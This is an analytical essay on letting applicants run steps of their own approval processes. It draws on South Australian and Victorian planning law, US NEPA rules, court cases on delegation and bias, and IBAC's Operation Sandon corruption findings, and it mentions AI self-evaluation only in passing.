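# Letting Applicants Run Steps of Their Own Approval: Conflicts of Interest, Safeguards and AI Safety Evaluations

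## How an approval process works and which steps a proponent may run

An approval process is the procedure a public authority follows when somebody asks permission to do something the law otherwise forbids, such as opening a quarry or turning farmland into housing lots. The proponent is the person or company that wants the approval and would benefit from it. The regulator is the authority that grants or refuses it, which may be a minister, a department, a local council or a specialised agency. The decision itself is usually a small part of the work. Before it, somebody has to study the site, write to the neighbours, read their replies, get expert advice on disputed points and summarise all of this for the decision-maker.

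Some regulators carry out every step of an approval process with their own staff. Others keep the decision but let the proponent carry out some of the steps, which is called procedural delegation. There are many examples in planning and environmental law, and AI companies do the same when they test their own models under a government's rules. Delegation puts someone with a stake in the answer in charge of part of the inquiry, and how much that matters depends a good deal on which part.

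### The usual sequence

Suppose a company holds an option to buy a disused factory and wants the site rezoned for flats. It starts by making a request. If the regulator thinks the idea is worth pursuing, it gives authorisation, which allows the process to begin but doesn't guarantee an outcome. The next step is notice, which means telling affected people and bodies about the proposal and how they can respond. For the factory, that might mean letters to adjoining owners, a sign on the fence and a page on a government website. Australian planners call the period when the documents are open to the public "exhibition". A submission is a written comment or objection made in response to notice.

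The regulator can settle some submissions by changing the proposal. The rest may lead to a panel referral, in which independent experts advise on the proposal and the unresolved submissions. Somebody then writes a report on the results, and the decision-maker rules on the proposal. The regulator's procedural guidelines give instructions for carrying out each step. The record consists of the documents and evidence on which the regulator bases its decision.

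The City of Stonnington's *Requesting a Planning Scheme amendment*, a Melbourne council's guide for applicants, sets out the order of steps. After exhibition ends, the council considers the submissions and can abandon the proposal, change it or refer it to a panel. People whose submissions went to the panel can address it. The council then reads the panel's report and adopts, changes or abandons the amendment. If the council adopts it, the Minister for Planning makes the final decision. Everyone involved works largely from what the previous person passed on. The Minister has probably not visited the site or read the neighbours' letters, so whoever runs the earlier steps helps shape the record used to make the decision.

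### South Australia: the developer as "designated entity"

South Australia lets proponents run surprisingly many of the steps in changing its Planning and Design Code, the single statewide rulebook on what may be built where. A change to the code, called a Code Amendment, can rezone one parcel of land. The South Australian Government's *Planning and Design Code Amendment Toolkit* (2024) explains the process to proponents under the Planning, Development and Infrastructure Act 2016. Amendments can be proposed by councils, state agencies, infrastructure providers and "private proponents", meaning landowners or developers with a legal or equitable interest in the land, even if that interest is only an option to purchase.

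The private proponent first lodges a Proposal to Initiate, which covers the scope of the change, the planning case for it, its fit with state and regional plans, the local council's views, and the investigations and consultation the proponent has done or intends to do. The proponent also says whether it wants to run the process itself and, if so, lists the qualifications of the consultants or employees who would do the work. The department checks that the papers are complete, charges a fee and sorts the proposal into a simple, moderate or complex stream. The State Planning Commission, a statutory body, then advises the Minister for Planning. The Commission can specify extra investigations and name people the proponent must consult.

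At this point, the Minister decides whether the process may begin and on what conditions. The Minister also chooses who will run it, either the private proponent or the chief executive of the department. The one chosen becomes the "designated entity".

From there the designated entity does most of the work:

- It investigates the site, which can mean studies of traffic, contamination, flooding, bushfire risk, native vegetation or Aboriginal heritage. In most cases it has to hire a specialist.
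- It instructs the department on the wording and maps it needs. Officials draft these so that the Code stays consistent, and in doing so they do not assess whether the policy is a good one.
- It writes an engagement plan, "engagement" being the state's word for notice and consultation together. It works out who has an interest in the amendment, how closely to involve each of them, and what the public can and cannot influence.
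- It carries out the engagement.
- It reviews and summarises the submissions, assesses the issues in them and decides whether to change the proposal.
- It writes the engagement report for the Minister, including an evaluation of how well its own engagement met the state's Community Engagement Charter.

The charter, which supplies the main procedural guidelines, consists of principles such as "genuine" and "fit for purpose". It deliberately sets no prescriptive minimums, such as a minimum consultation period, so that each plan can suit its community. Even so, owners and occupiers of affected and adjacent land must get notice, for which the government supplies a template. Any council the amendment specifically affects must also get notice, and the public must be able to respond through the state's planning website. The Minister can also require further approval before engagement starts. A private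 proponent may buy owners' details from the council's rating records to find the neighbours, but using them for marketing is a criminal offence.

The South Australian Government's one-page flowchart, *Code Amendments Initiated by Proponents*, shows seven steps between the Minister's permission to begin and the lodging of the finished amendment. The designated entity runs five of them. In the other two, the department drafts Code text and maps and returns them to the designated entity to finalise.

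The finished package then goes to the department, which assesses whether the engagement complied with the charter. The department refers the matter to the Commission if somebody has complained about the process, if the department's own chief executive ran it, or if the responsible official believes the designated entity breached the charter. The Commission can order more engagement. If the designated entity has not complied within 15 business days, the Commission may do the work itself and recover the cost. The Minister can adopt, alter, split or reject the amendment. Adopted amendments go to a parliamentary committee within 28 days of taking effect, and either house can disallow them.

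The Minister approves the start and makes the decision, and the Commission advises. The Commission is the nearest thing to an independent expert body, as there is no panel referral in the ordinary sense, but its involvement near the end is often optional. The Minister may consult it about an amendment he or she considers significant, and must consult it where there is a cost-recovery agreement, for example where a council runs the process and a developer pays. That duty does not apply when the developer both pays for and runs the amendment. Nor does such an amendment go to the Commission automatically for a charter check, whereas one run by the chief executive does. This difference has some logic, because the department can check a developer's work more credibly than its own chief's. Still, the arrangement with the most private control gets the Commission's scrutiny at the end only if a neighbour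 complains, an official suspects a breach or the Minister asks for it.

The South Australian Parliament's *Statutes Amendment (Planning, Infrastructure and Other Matters) Act 2025* (2025), which received assent in November 2025, makes minor changes to this process. Its changes to section 73 of the 2016 Act, which governs how amendments are prepared, do not alter the designated entity's tasks. One new subsection lets the Minister approve the start of an amendment without the Commission's advice, in circumstances that regulations will define. Another gives the Minister 10 business days to publish any advice the Commission gives at the decision stage.

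The change to parliamentary scrutiny is larger. Under the old wording, the Commission prepared the report that went to the parliamentary committee with each adopted amendment. Under the new wording, the Minister prepares it, and the committee must also receive a copy of the engagement report. When a private proponent ran the process, the committee will therefore receive the proponent's account of the consultation and a report from the Minister who approved the result. The Commission is no longer involved at that stage, and in some cases it is not involved at the start either.

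These provisions begin on a day fixed by proclamation. How often the Commission's opening advice will be omitted depends on the regulations. PlanSA's *Summary of the Draft Planning, Development and Infrastructure (General) (Miscellaneous) Amendment Regulations* (2026) includes draft changes that follow from the Act.

### Victoria: anyone may ask, the council runs it

In neighbouring Victoria, a developer with the same factory site would have a much smaller part in the process. The rulebooks there are called planning schemes, and the local council is normally the planning authority, the body in charge of amending them. Anyone may ask the council for an amendment. According to *Amendments to Victoria's planning laws have commenced*, a summary by the law firm Ashurst, these requests have followed a formal procedure since 25 November 2025. The applicant pays a fee, and the council either refuses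 the request or seeks the Minister's authorisation to prepare the amendment. The council must notify the applicant of its decision and send the Minister a copy.

Lawyers and officials sometimes call these amendments "proponent-led" or "proponent-initiated", which can mislead readers from South Australia. The proponent makes only the request. Once the Minister has authorised an amendment, the council gives notice, receives the submissions, decides which changes to accept and handles any panel referral. Since October 2025, a council acting as planning authority has also had to withhold from the panel any submission it considers frivolous, vexatious or wholly irrelevant.

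A second, bigger set of changes comes from the Victorian Parliament's *Planning Amendment (Better Decisions Made Faster) Act 2026* (2026). According to the Victorian Government's page about the reforms, the part on planning scheme amendments starts on 1 March 2027. A new Liberal and Nationals government inherits that date. It was in office by 1 December 2026 and, according to the Premier of Victoria's *A fresh start for the Victorian Public Service* (2026), was reorganising its departments.

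The Act sorts amendments by impact and gives each category its own pathway. *Understanding 'the biggest shake-up in decades' of Victoria's planning system*, by the lawyers Johnstone, McLellan and Kamal, has the fullest account.

| Pathway | Notice and submissions | Panel referral |
|---|---|---|
| Low impact | Targeted consultation with prescribed authorities, native title holders, Traditional Owners and certain landowners; no general exhibition | None, unless the Minister refers the amendment |
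| Medium impact | Public notice and exhibition | None, unless the Minister wants independent advice |
| High impact | Public notice and exhibition | Compulsory |

On every pathway, the planning authority publishes an engagement report, then decides whether to adopt the amendment. The low-impact pathway goes further than the one Victoria created under the same name in 2025, which removed the panel but kept public exhibition. The public's position weakens even on the high-impact pathway. As Johnstone and colleagues read the Act, the panel "may" have regard to submissions but need not. The rules of natural justice, the legal duty to give people a fair hearing, will also no longer bind the panel. Much will depend on which amendments the regulations assign to each category. The planners' professional body, PIA (2026), reported in June that the department was drafting these regulations, along with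 minimum contents for the engagement plan that every amendment will need.

South Australia lets a proponent take over some of these steps, but the 2026 Act does not appear to. None of the summaries by Johnstone and colleagues, the government or PIA mentions a power for the proponent to give notice, collect submissions or refer them to a panel. In the lawyers' account, the planning authority is responsible for consultation, the report and adoption. Summaries can omit a clause, so these are good evidence of the Act's general design but weaker evidence that neither the Act nor its regulations contain such a power.

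### Why regulators hand steps over

Delay is the most common complaint. A council with a queue of requests gets to each one when it can, while a developer paying interest on a site wants the letters sent this month and will hire people to send them. The planning consultancy Urbis wrote in *Pathways, proportion, and process* that Victoria's amendment process had long been "plagued with uncertainty". The state's Red Tape Commissioner reviewed planning and building approvals in 2021 and, according to Ashurst, recommended a more streamlined amendment process, among other things.

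The Bill that followed shows where the government thought the process was being held up. Maddocks' *Further reform to Victoria's planning system proposed*, another law firm's briefing, links the Bill to the Commissioner's recommendations and summarises its contents. Low-impact amendments would not go to a panel, and a panel could treat near-identical submissions as one. A council that refused a request would have to give written reasons, and the Minister could revive an amendment that a council had abandoned. Councils would have no fixed deadline for answering a request, though the Minister could set one of six weeks or more.

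Victoria tried to reduce delay by cutting steps and by giving the Minister ways to bypass a reluctant council. None of these changes moved a step from the council to the proponent. Slow procedure is therefore a reason to change the procedure, and letting the proponent run a step is only one way to do that. One advantage it has over Victoria's method is that the step still takes place, so neighbours are still notified, though by the developer.

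The second argument is cost. South Australia charges private proponents on a "user pays" principle, because rezoning can greatly increase the value of their land. It seems fair that taxpayers should not fund a flood study for a project that profits someone else. But a proponent can pay for a step without running it. The South Australian Government notes that some councils already have policies for developer-funded amendments, and in some of these the council still does the drafting and bills the developer.

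The same is largely true of scarce staff. A small council is unlikely to employ a hydrologist, a traffic engineer and a heritage specialist, so it would have to hire them from the same firms the developer uses. Delegation changes who writes the consultant's brief and who reads the first draft.

The proponent's knowledge is harder to replace. The developer of the factory site knows how many trucks the building work will need, where the driveway could move to, and which concessions would make the project unviable. When a neighbour objects to the driveway, the developer can redraw it that evening, while a council officer would have to ask first. This is a good reason to have the proponent in the room when people raise concerns, but a much weaker reason to have the proponent summarise those concerns afterwards, since summarising requires no special knowledge of the project.

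### A scale of delegation

The reasons are stronger for some steps than for others, so it helps to rank the steps by how much judgement each involves. This has little to do with how much labour a step takes. Posting two thousand letters to a fixed list of addresses takes days but requires almost no decisions. Summarising two hundred objections on one page may take an afternoon, yet it requires judgement in nearly every sentence.

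Other Australian regulators fall between these extremes. For the largest projects in New South Wales, the proponent carries out engagement and must then show how it was consistent with the NSW Department of Planning and Environment's *Undertaking Engagement Guidelines for State Significant Projects* (2023). Under EPA Victoria's *Community engagement requirements*, applicants must also supply evidence of what they did and how they responded to the issues people raised. They must include a register that records the method, date, participants' names and concerns for each contact.

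| What the proponent does | What it gets to judge | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a standard notice to a fixed class of people | Very little | South Australia, for owners and occupiers of affected and adjacent land |
| Plans the engagement | Whom else to approach, by what means and for how long | South Australia |
| Runs the engagement and logs the responses | How to present the proposal, and how to word a concern in the log | New South Wales, EPA Victoria, South Australia |
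| Investigates the effects | Which experts to hire and what to ask them | South Australia |
| Summarises and answers submissions | Which objections count as issues, and whether they call for a change | South Australia |
| Chooses which disputes go to a panel | What the independent experts will see | Neither state: in Victoria the choice lies with the planning authority or the Minister |
| Drafts the findings | The reasons on which the decision will rest | South Australia comes close |

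The order of the middle rows is debatable. An investigation can involve more judgement than a summary, particularly where the science is unsettled, but a regulator can remove most of that judgement by fixing the method in advance.

In the last row, a South Australian Minister receives an engagement report and a final amendment document, both completed by the designated entity, and may adopt the amendment unchanged. The findings are legally the Minister's, but if the Minister adds nothing to the papers, the only written account of why the objections failed will be the developer's. On its face, this is still delegation of procedure, and the courts have had to work out when such an arrangement becomes delegation of the decision.

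## Handing over the procedure and handing over the decision

There is a simple argument that procedural delegation does no harm:

1. The regulator keeps the decision.
2. It makes that decision on the record.
3. The record comes out the same whoever runs the steps.
4. So the outcome comes out the same too.

If the same official reads the same papers under the same law, it is hard to see why the decision should depend on whether a council officer or a developer's consultant assembled them. Anyone who thinks delegation changes outcomes therefore has to dispute a premise. Constitutional challengers usually dispute the claim that the regulator keeps the decision, and they mostly fail. The claim that the record stays the same is much weaker.

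### Who has the final say

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a private company that helps work out what telecommunications carriers owe to a public fund. The fund subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each carrier pays a percentage of its revenue, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the percentage every quarter. The FCC relies on the Universal Service Administrative Company, a private non-profit it appointed to run the fund. The company adds up the revenue that carriers expect to earn and estimates what the subsidies will cost. Dividing the cost by the revenue gives the percentage, which was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022.

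The organisation Consumers' Research argued that the FCC had let a private company set what amounted to a tax. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the combination of Congress's grant of power to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on the company was unconstitutional, even if neither was unconstitutional on its own.

The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan's opinion compares two old cases about coal. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. In 1940 it upheld a replacement law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices, and an agency could approve, reject or change them. The 1940 law survived because the agency could reject the proposals. The Court did not require the boards to be disinterested, and the companies on them plainly had a stake in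 the price of coal.

The FCC has that power and more. It appoints the company's board, approves its budget and hears complaints about its actions afresh. The company may not make policy, and when a rule is unclear it must ask the FCC what to do. Consumers' Research replied that the FCC approves the company's figures almost automatically. Kagan answered that the figures cannot take effect without the agency's approval, and that this approval is enough "regardless of how freely given". She also doubted that the FCC must be inattentive just because it rarely revises the figures. The company shares its projections with the FCC informally before publishing them, so the two may settle disagreements privately. The company's task is also narrow, so they may have little to disagree about.

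As constitutional law, this allows a lot of delegation. But the Court was deciding who held governing authority, so it did not need to find that the FCC's own staff would have calculated the same percentage. The facts were also mild, because the company was not applying for anything and half of its job was arithmetic on forms that others had filled in.

Canada's leading case makes a similar distinction for different reasons. In 1961 British Columbia licensed a forestry firm to log part of Haida Gwaii, islands to which the Haida people have claimed title for more than a century. The province replaced the licence in 1981, 1995 and 2000, and in 1999 it approved a transfer to the timber company Weyerhaeuser. The Haida had objected since at least 1994. The province's Court of Appeal held that both the government and Weyerhaeuser had a duty to consult the Haida and accommodate their interests.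 In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that only the government had this duty.

The Supreme Court of Canada reasoned that the duty to consult comes from the Crown's assumption of sovereignty over land that Aboriginal peoples already held. A timber company has assumed no sovereignty, so it cannot owe that duty. The court accepted that the Crown may delegate "procedural aspects" of consultation to a company that wants to develop the land, and noted that this often happens in environmental assessments. Legal responsibility stays with the Crown. If a company consults badly on the Crown's behalf, the Crown has failed in its duty, which gives a government some reason to watch the company. The company can still be liable for its own negligence, dishonesty or breach of contract.

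The case is less useful for finding the limits of delegation than its fame might suggest. The minister had refused to consult the Haida at all about replacing the licence, so the judges didn't have to decide how poor a delegated consultation could be and still count.

The province argued that it consulted the Haida later, when it issued cutting permits, but the court thought this was too late. The court noted that the licence holder prepares the inventories and the timber supply analysis that the province uses to calculate how much timber the holder may cut each year, and that this figure shapes the permits. By the time the Haida could comment on a permit, they could do little about the volume of logging, which rested on the licence holder's technical work.

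### Whose analysis the regulator reads

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before they take major actions that would significantly affect the environment, but it does not stop them from approving a harmful project. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), quoting the Supreme Court, describes NEPA as "a purely procedural statute". Procedure is all the protection that NEPA offers, so it is not very reassuring to hear that an agency has delegated only the procedure.

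An early test was the Second Circuit's *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972). New York's state power authority wanted to build a high-voltage line through Greene and Schoharie counties, clearing a strip about 35 miles long and 150 feet wide. It wrote its own impact statement, which began with the claim that the line would have no significant adverse impact on the environment. The Federal Power Commission checked the statement's form, sent it to other agencies for comment and ordered a hearing. The Commission planned to issue its own statement only with its final decision. A county planning board, a town and a residents' association went to court.

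The judges held that the Commission had "abdicated a significant part of its responsibility" by substituting the applicant's statement for its own. They gave three reasons:

- An applicant's statement is likely to rest on self-serving assumptions.
- Opponents usually lack the money and technical expertise to put it right.
- Alternatives may drop out of sight when everyone starts from the applicant's account.

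The Commission replied that its staff had investigated alternatives in the field and would testify about them. The court did not think testimony could replace a single coherent analysis that others could attack. It ordered the staff to write one before the hearing examiner's initial decision and gave the opponents the right to comment on it and cross-examine witnesses.

The court objected to an agency having no analysis of its own, not to applicants supplying information. It pointed the Commission to the Atomic Energy Commission, which still required a report from the applicant but wrote its own draft before asking other agencies for their views.

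The judges did not think the record would stay the same whoever compiled it, and they explained how it would change. However, they were reasoning about incentives and had no two records to compare. ELR's *Greene County Planning Bd. v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1976) reports that the Commission later authorised a line through the same valley and that the court upheld the decision. This gives defenders of delegation some support, since it shows that a better record need not lead to a different decision. But one case is little evidence of how often it would, and an approval can come with a different route or stricter conditions.

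Congress changed this in 2023 with section 107(f) of NEPA, which tells agencies to set procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare the environmental review itself under the agency's supervision. This covers both full impact statements and environmental assessments, the shorter documents for projects with smaller or unknown effects. The agency must "independently evaluate" the document and take responsibility for its contents. It must also finish an impact statement within two years and an assessment within one, unless it extends the deadline in consultation with the sponsor. If the agency misses the deadline, the sponsor whose work it is evaluating can sue.

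The law professor Dan Farber criticised the provision within weeks, in Legal Planet's *Having the Fox Guard the Henhouse?* (2023). He objected mainly to the conflict of interest, but he also found the drafting odd. The federal agency must provide guidance and take part when a state agency prepares an impact statement for a federally funded project, but its help is optional when a private company prepares one. Farber could see no reason to supervise a state government more closely than a developer.

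He also asked whether an agency could satisfy the requirement for independent evaluation simply by certifying that it had done one, or whether it would have to consult other agencies or write a separate paper on the controversial points. He compared this to trial courts that ask each side to submit proposed findings of fact. Appeal judges tend to be unhappy when the trial judge merely signs the winner's version. According to Legal Planet, Farber expected courts to be similarly sceptical of applicants' environmental reviews, because an applicant will always favour going ahead with its own project. NEPA separately requires scientific integrity and reliable data, which gave him some hope that agencies could not give applicants unlimited discretion.

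Farber left much of this for the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that oversees NEPA, to settle by regulation. CEQ has since repealed all its NEPA regulations, finalising the repeal in January 2026. Its non-binding replacement, the *Agency NEPA Procedures Template*, repeats the statute's words about independent evaluation but adds no method. Under the template, the agency works with the sponsor to define the project's purpose and, where appropriate, a reasonable range of alternatives. The agency also "may request" the sponsor's file of data and correspondence, and if it doesn't, it will have trouble finding out what the sponsor left out.

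The departments have followed with their own versions. Interior's final rule, in force since 24 February 2026, keeps the provisions on applicant preparation in binding regulations and moves most other NEPA procedures to a handbook that the department can change more quickly. According to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), the bureaus keep discretion over whether to seek public input. This matters because the *Greene County* judges relied on opponents being able to comment on the analysis.

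Interior does guard against conflicts of interest when it hires the writer itself. A contractor working under a bureau's direction must declare that it has no financial or other interest in the outcome, according to the regulation as it appeared in February 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules. Applicants come under a separate section, and they could hardly sign that declaration truthfully because they have an interest in the outcome.

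The Department of Agriculture has gone further. In April 2026, USDA's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2026) finalized the department's July 2025 interim rule with minor changes. WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026) explains that applicants may prepare assessments, impact statements and the papers for a categorical exclusion, which is a class of action that normally needs neither an assessment nor a statement. The department reasoned that it would be inconsistent to let applicants write the long documents but not the short one. That reasoning is fair as regards labour, but the short paper supports a conclusion that no fuller review is necessary, so if it contains an error, there may be no later chance to notice the problem.

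Sponsors can also pay for a faster deadline. When the sponsor writes the review, the fee is 125 percent of the expected cost of supervising it, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 42, §4336f*. If that money reaches the staff who do the evaluating, it might help with the problem that independent evaluation takes time.

### Formal and real authority

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can have formal authority without real authority. She may overrule her subordinate, but if he knows far more than she does and their aims are close enough, she will usually do better to accept his proposals.

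In their model a boss and a subordinate choose among several projects, at least one of them disastrous for each. The projects look identical to anyone who has not studied them. The boss studies them successfully with probability *E*, and the more effort she puts in, the higher *E* becomes. The subordinate succeeds with probability *e*. If the boss is informed, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected payoff is

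*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort. The middle term covers the cases in which she approves a proposal that she has not studied. She isn't being lazy or corrupt. Choosing blind could land her with a disaster, and doing nothing would earn her nothing. In these cases the subordinate has real authority although he has no formal authority at all. Overload and urgency make them more common, because both leave the boss less time to learn.

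Aghion and Tirole also found an advantage in this arrangement. A subordinate works harder to find good proposals when he expects the boss to accept them. Likewise, a developer who knew the council would redo every traffic study might see little point in commissioning a careful one.

Suppose a regulator receives 100 proposals each year, of which 70 deserve approval and 30 do not. Approving a good proposal brings the public a benefit of 1, approving a bad one does harm of 2, and refusing either counts as zero. The staff have time to check 20 proposals properly, and a proper check always reveals whether a proposal is good. They read only a summary of each of the other 80. When proponents write the summaries, all 100 recommend approval.

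If the staff pick 20 files at random, they should find about 14 good proposals and 6 bad ones. The other 80 contain 56 good and 24 bad. Approving all 80 unread brings a benefit of 56 and a harm of 48, a small net gain of 8. Refusing them all brings nothing, so a sensible regulator approves them. Now suppose that impartial writers produce the summaries and flag 20 of the 30 bad proposals, with no false alarms. The staff use their 20 checks on those files, refuse them and approve the rest.

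| What the regulator does | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals refused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks all 100 files | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Checks 20 at random, approves the rest on proponents' summaries | 24 | 0 | 22 |
| Checks 20 at random, refuses the rest | 0 | 56 | 14 |
| Checks the 20 that impartial summaries flag, approves the rest | 10 | 0 | 50 |

The regulator has the final say on every file in the table. With the same law, staff and number of checks, impartial summaries cut the bad approvals from 24 to 10. The size of the gap depends on the invented numbers, and the example assumes that the risk of a check does not make proponents more candid. If a bad approval did harm of 3, the regulator would do better to refuse everything it had not checked, including 56 good proposals. But some gap will remain wherever the regulator cannot check everything and the summaries depend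 on who writes them.

Even if a regulator keeps the decision and decides on the record, the outcome may still depend on who ran the steps. Deciding on the record makes this problem worse, because it gives more influence to whoever compiles the record. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* protects formal authority, which is probably enough for a constitutional rule about who may govern. The judges in *Greene County* were concerned with real authority, and wanted the Commission to know enough to disagree with the applicant.

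### Where the line falls in practice

A proponent who only posts the regulator's letters to a fixed list makes almost no decisions. The task is similar to adding up carriers' revenue forms, and nothing in the Canadian or American cases suggests that a court would object. The regulator still needs some proof of posting, because otherwise it can't tell whether a neighbour who doesn't reply has no objection or never got the letter.

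A flood study is less clear, because the legal delegation is the same whether the proponent supplies only labour or in practice makes the decision. If the regulator sets the method, receives the data and employs somebody who can rerun the model, the proponent has supplied only labour. But if nobody on the regulator's staff can tell a good flood model from a bad one, the proponent's consultant has in practice decided the predicted flood level, much as the licence holder's timber analysis shaped the logging limit on Haida Gwaii.

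How much an official relies on a proponent's summary of submissions depends on how many submissions there are. If twelve letters are attached, the official can read them quickly and ignore the summary. If there are nine hundred, the official will rely on the summary, and attaching the originals does little more than let someone complain afterwards. A rule that permits or forbids proponents' summaries regardless of the number of submissions will therefore be too strict for some proposals and too lax for others.

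The hardest case is when the proponent drafts the findings and the regulator signs them. This looks lawful under the standard in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, because the findings have no effect until somebody with authority adopts them. The *Greene County* judges would have rejected it. Section 107(f) now comes close to allowing it in the United States, since a sponsor may write the whole analysis on which an agency's findings rest, provided that the agency evaluates it independently. The arrangement is similar when a South Australian minister adopts an amendment based on the developer's own engagement report.

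An official's signature on an unaltered draft doesn't show who made the decision. As Kagan pointed out, the official may have argued over earlier versions, or there may have been little to argue about. A better test is whether the official could have written a different finding. An official who has read the main objections and can explain why they failed, without consulting the proponent, has made the decision, even if the wording is the proponent's. Otherwise the official has only formal authority, and the proponent has in effect approved its own proposal.

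Officials also sign drafts by their own colleagues without reading them closely, and few people object. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, *α* is high when a colleague writes the draft, because the colleague wants roughly what the signer wants, so the signer loses little by trusting it. People object to a proponent's draft because they believe *α* is lower, since the proponent gains from one answer and will write the draft to favor it.

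## What counts as a conflict of interest, and how it produces bias

People distrust a proponent's draft because the proponent wants approval. But wanting an outcome isn't misconduct, and nearly everyone who takes part in an approval process wants something from it. A neighbour who objects to flats on the factory site may be protecting her view or the value of her house, and few people would say she should keep quiet because of that.

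People have an interest if they stand to gain or lose from the outcome, and a conflict of interest if they stand to gain from one outcome and also have a duty to act impartially. They are biased if their judgement leans towards one answer for reasons unconnected with the merits, and they appear biased if a fair-minded observer might reasonably fear that it does. If a consultant whose bonus depends on approval still summarises the objections fairly, she has a conflict of interest but is not biased. A council officer with nothing to gain may be biased because he detests apartment blocks, and a register of financial interests would not reveal this.

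When the developer writes the planning case for its own flats, it has an interest but no conflict, because readers know who wrote the document and expect an argument. The conflict begins when the developer accepts a task that calls for impartiality, such as working out which neighbours to notify or reporting what they said. It remains even if the developer does the work impeccably.

Whether a delegated step creates a conflict therefore depends partly on what the regulator asks for. If the procedural guidelines require the applicant's response to submissions, the consultant may argue her client's case, and an official will read the response as argument. She must be fair to people who oppose her client if the guidelines instead require a summary of the issues raised. But someone still has to write an impartial summary, even if the consultant's document is called a response. In South Australia,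 the designated entity describes the objections, answers them and evaluates its own consultation in a single engagement report.

### Judging one's own cause

Under an old common law rule, nobody may be the judge in their own cause. The modern Australian test comes from the High Court of Australia's decision in *Ebner v The Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000). A judge must stand aside if a fair-minded observer with no legal training might reasonably fear that the judge might not decide the question impartially. Lawyers call this apprehended bias. Because of the two "mights", a challenger has to establish only a possibility and doesn't have to prove what the judge was thinking. But the challenger must identify the interest and explain how it could lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits. *The Rule Against Bias* (Groves, 2009) explains that the observer represents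 the general public, whose confidence the rule is meant to protect.

The test also covers officials, and it can apply to people who don't formally make the decision. The High Court of Australia's *Isbester v Knox City Council* (2015) concerned a Victorian council's order to destroy a Staffordshire terrier after an attack that wounded a person's finger. One council officer had directed the investigation, chosen the charges and instructed the solicitors who prosecuted the owner. She then organised the hearing on whether to destroy the dog, sat on the three-member panel, supplied it with evidence and drafted its reasons, although her superior held the power to decide.

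The court quashed the decision anyway. The officer stood to gain no money, but as the "moving force" behind the case she had an interest in having her view proved right. The judges thought this might affect her colleagues' judgement as well as hers. They added that they were implying nothing about how she had behaved, and the trial judge had found her diligent.

She had run most of the steps and also joined the deliberations, and the judges would not accept the combination. The High Court of Australia's *Hot Holdings Pty Ltd v Creasy* (2002) comes closer to a case of preparation alone. Several applicants had sought rights over the same land in Western Australia within a minute of one another, and Hot Holdings won the ballot for priority. The Minister for Mines then granted it an exploration licence on his department's advice. One official who handled that advice owned shares in a company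 with an option to buy into the licence. Two colleagues had already settled the advice, and he only had a subordinate draft it.

The court upheld the licence because the official's part was peripheral. Chief Justice Gleeson thought it plainly mattered whether the person with the shares was the typist or the head of the department. He contrasted the case with *Baker*, a Canadian decision about an immigration officer whose notes on an applicant served as the reasons for refusing her. The notes gave an appearance of prejudice, and the Canadian court set the refusal aside even though a superior had formally made the decision. Three other Australian judges left open what would follow if an interested person had done more to prepare the minister's material.

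A developer who summarises nine hundred letters for a minister has far more influence than the official with the shares, and perhaps as much as the Canadian officer. Even so, a neighbour in South Australia who challenged the decision for bias would probably lose. The fair-minded observer knows the legal setting, and Parliament there has allowed the minister to choose a private proponent for the job. The minister also knows who wrote the summary, and Gleeson remarked that decision-makers often act on information from sources that are not impartial. Courts are also more lenient with elected decision-makers. In *Isbester* the judges endorsed an earlier view that a fair-minded observer expects little more of a councillor than to have no personal interest and be willing to consider the application genuinely.

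The rule against bias therefore applies to decisions, and a proponent who only runs steps of the approval process is subject to it indirectly, if at all. Any legal duty of fairness on the proponent has to come from the statute and the procedural guidelines.

### Operation Sandon

A decision-maker who secretly takes an applicant's money has a much worse conflict. Victoria's Independent Broad-based Anti-corruption Commission (IBAC) investigated such a case in the City of Casey, on the south-eastern edge of Melbourne. Its *Operation Sandon Special Report* (2023) found that the developer and planning consultant John Woodman, or entities related to him, gave two councillors, Sam Aziz and Geoff Ablett, more than $550,000 each. In return, the councillors promoted his and his clients' interests on the council, and they repeatedly failed to declare a conflict.

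Woodman says none of the benefits were illegal or improper. IBAC makes its findings on the balance of probabilities and cannot declare anyone guilty of an offence. It has since charged Woodman with giving secret commissions, and Aziz with receiving them and with misconduct in public office and misuse of position. The case was still at a preliminary stage in February 2026, according to the Dandenong Star Journal's *Ex-mayor Aziz unable to appear in court due to illness* (2026).

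The largest of the four matters was Amendment C219, a proposal to turn industrial land in Cranbourne West into housing. In 2014 the council's own planners advised that there was no adequate justification for it. The council went ahead anyway, often without recording its reasons. Meanwhile, the landowners' representatives helped to set up a residents' group. A consultant registered the group's web address before its first meeting and edited its letters. Leighton Properties, one of the two landowners, paid the group's bills, including $28,798 for legal representation before an independent panel in November 2017. The panel heard that the group was giving voice to the community, but didn't know who was paying for it.

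The panel recommended rezoning 133 hectares, and the council adopted the amendment. The minister refused it in April 2020, after a departmental review found that the land was regionally significant for industry. According to *Operation Sandon*, IBAC's summary of the planning findings, the commission examined how officials made the decisions and not whether the decisions were right, so the investigation doesn't show whether the rezoning was a bad idea. IBAC also accepted that some residents really did want houses there.

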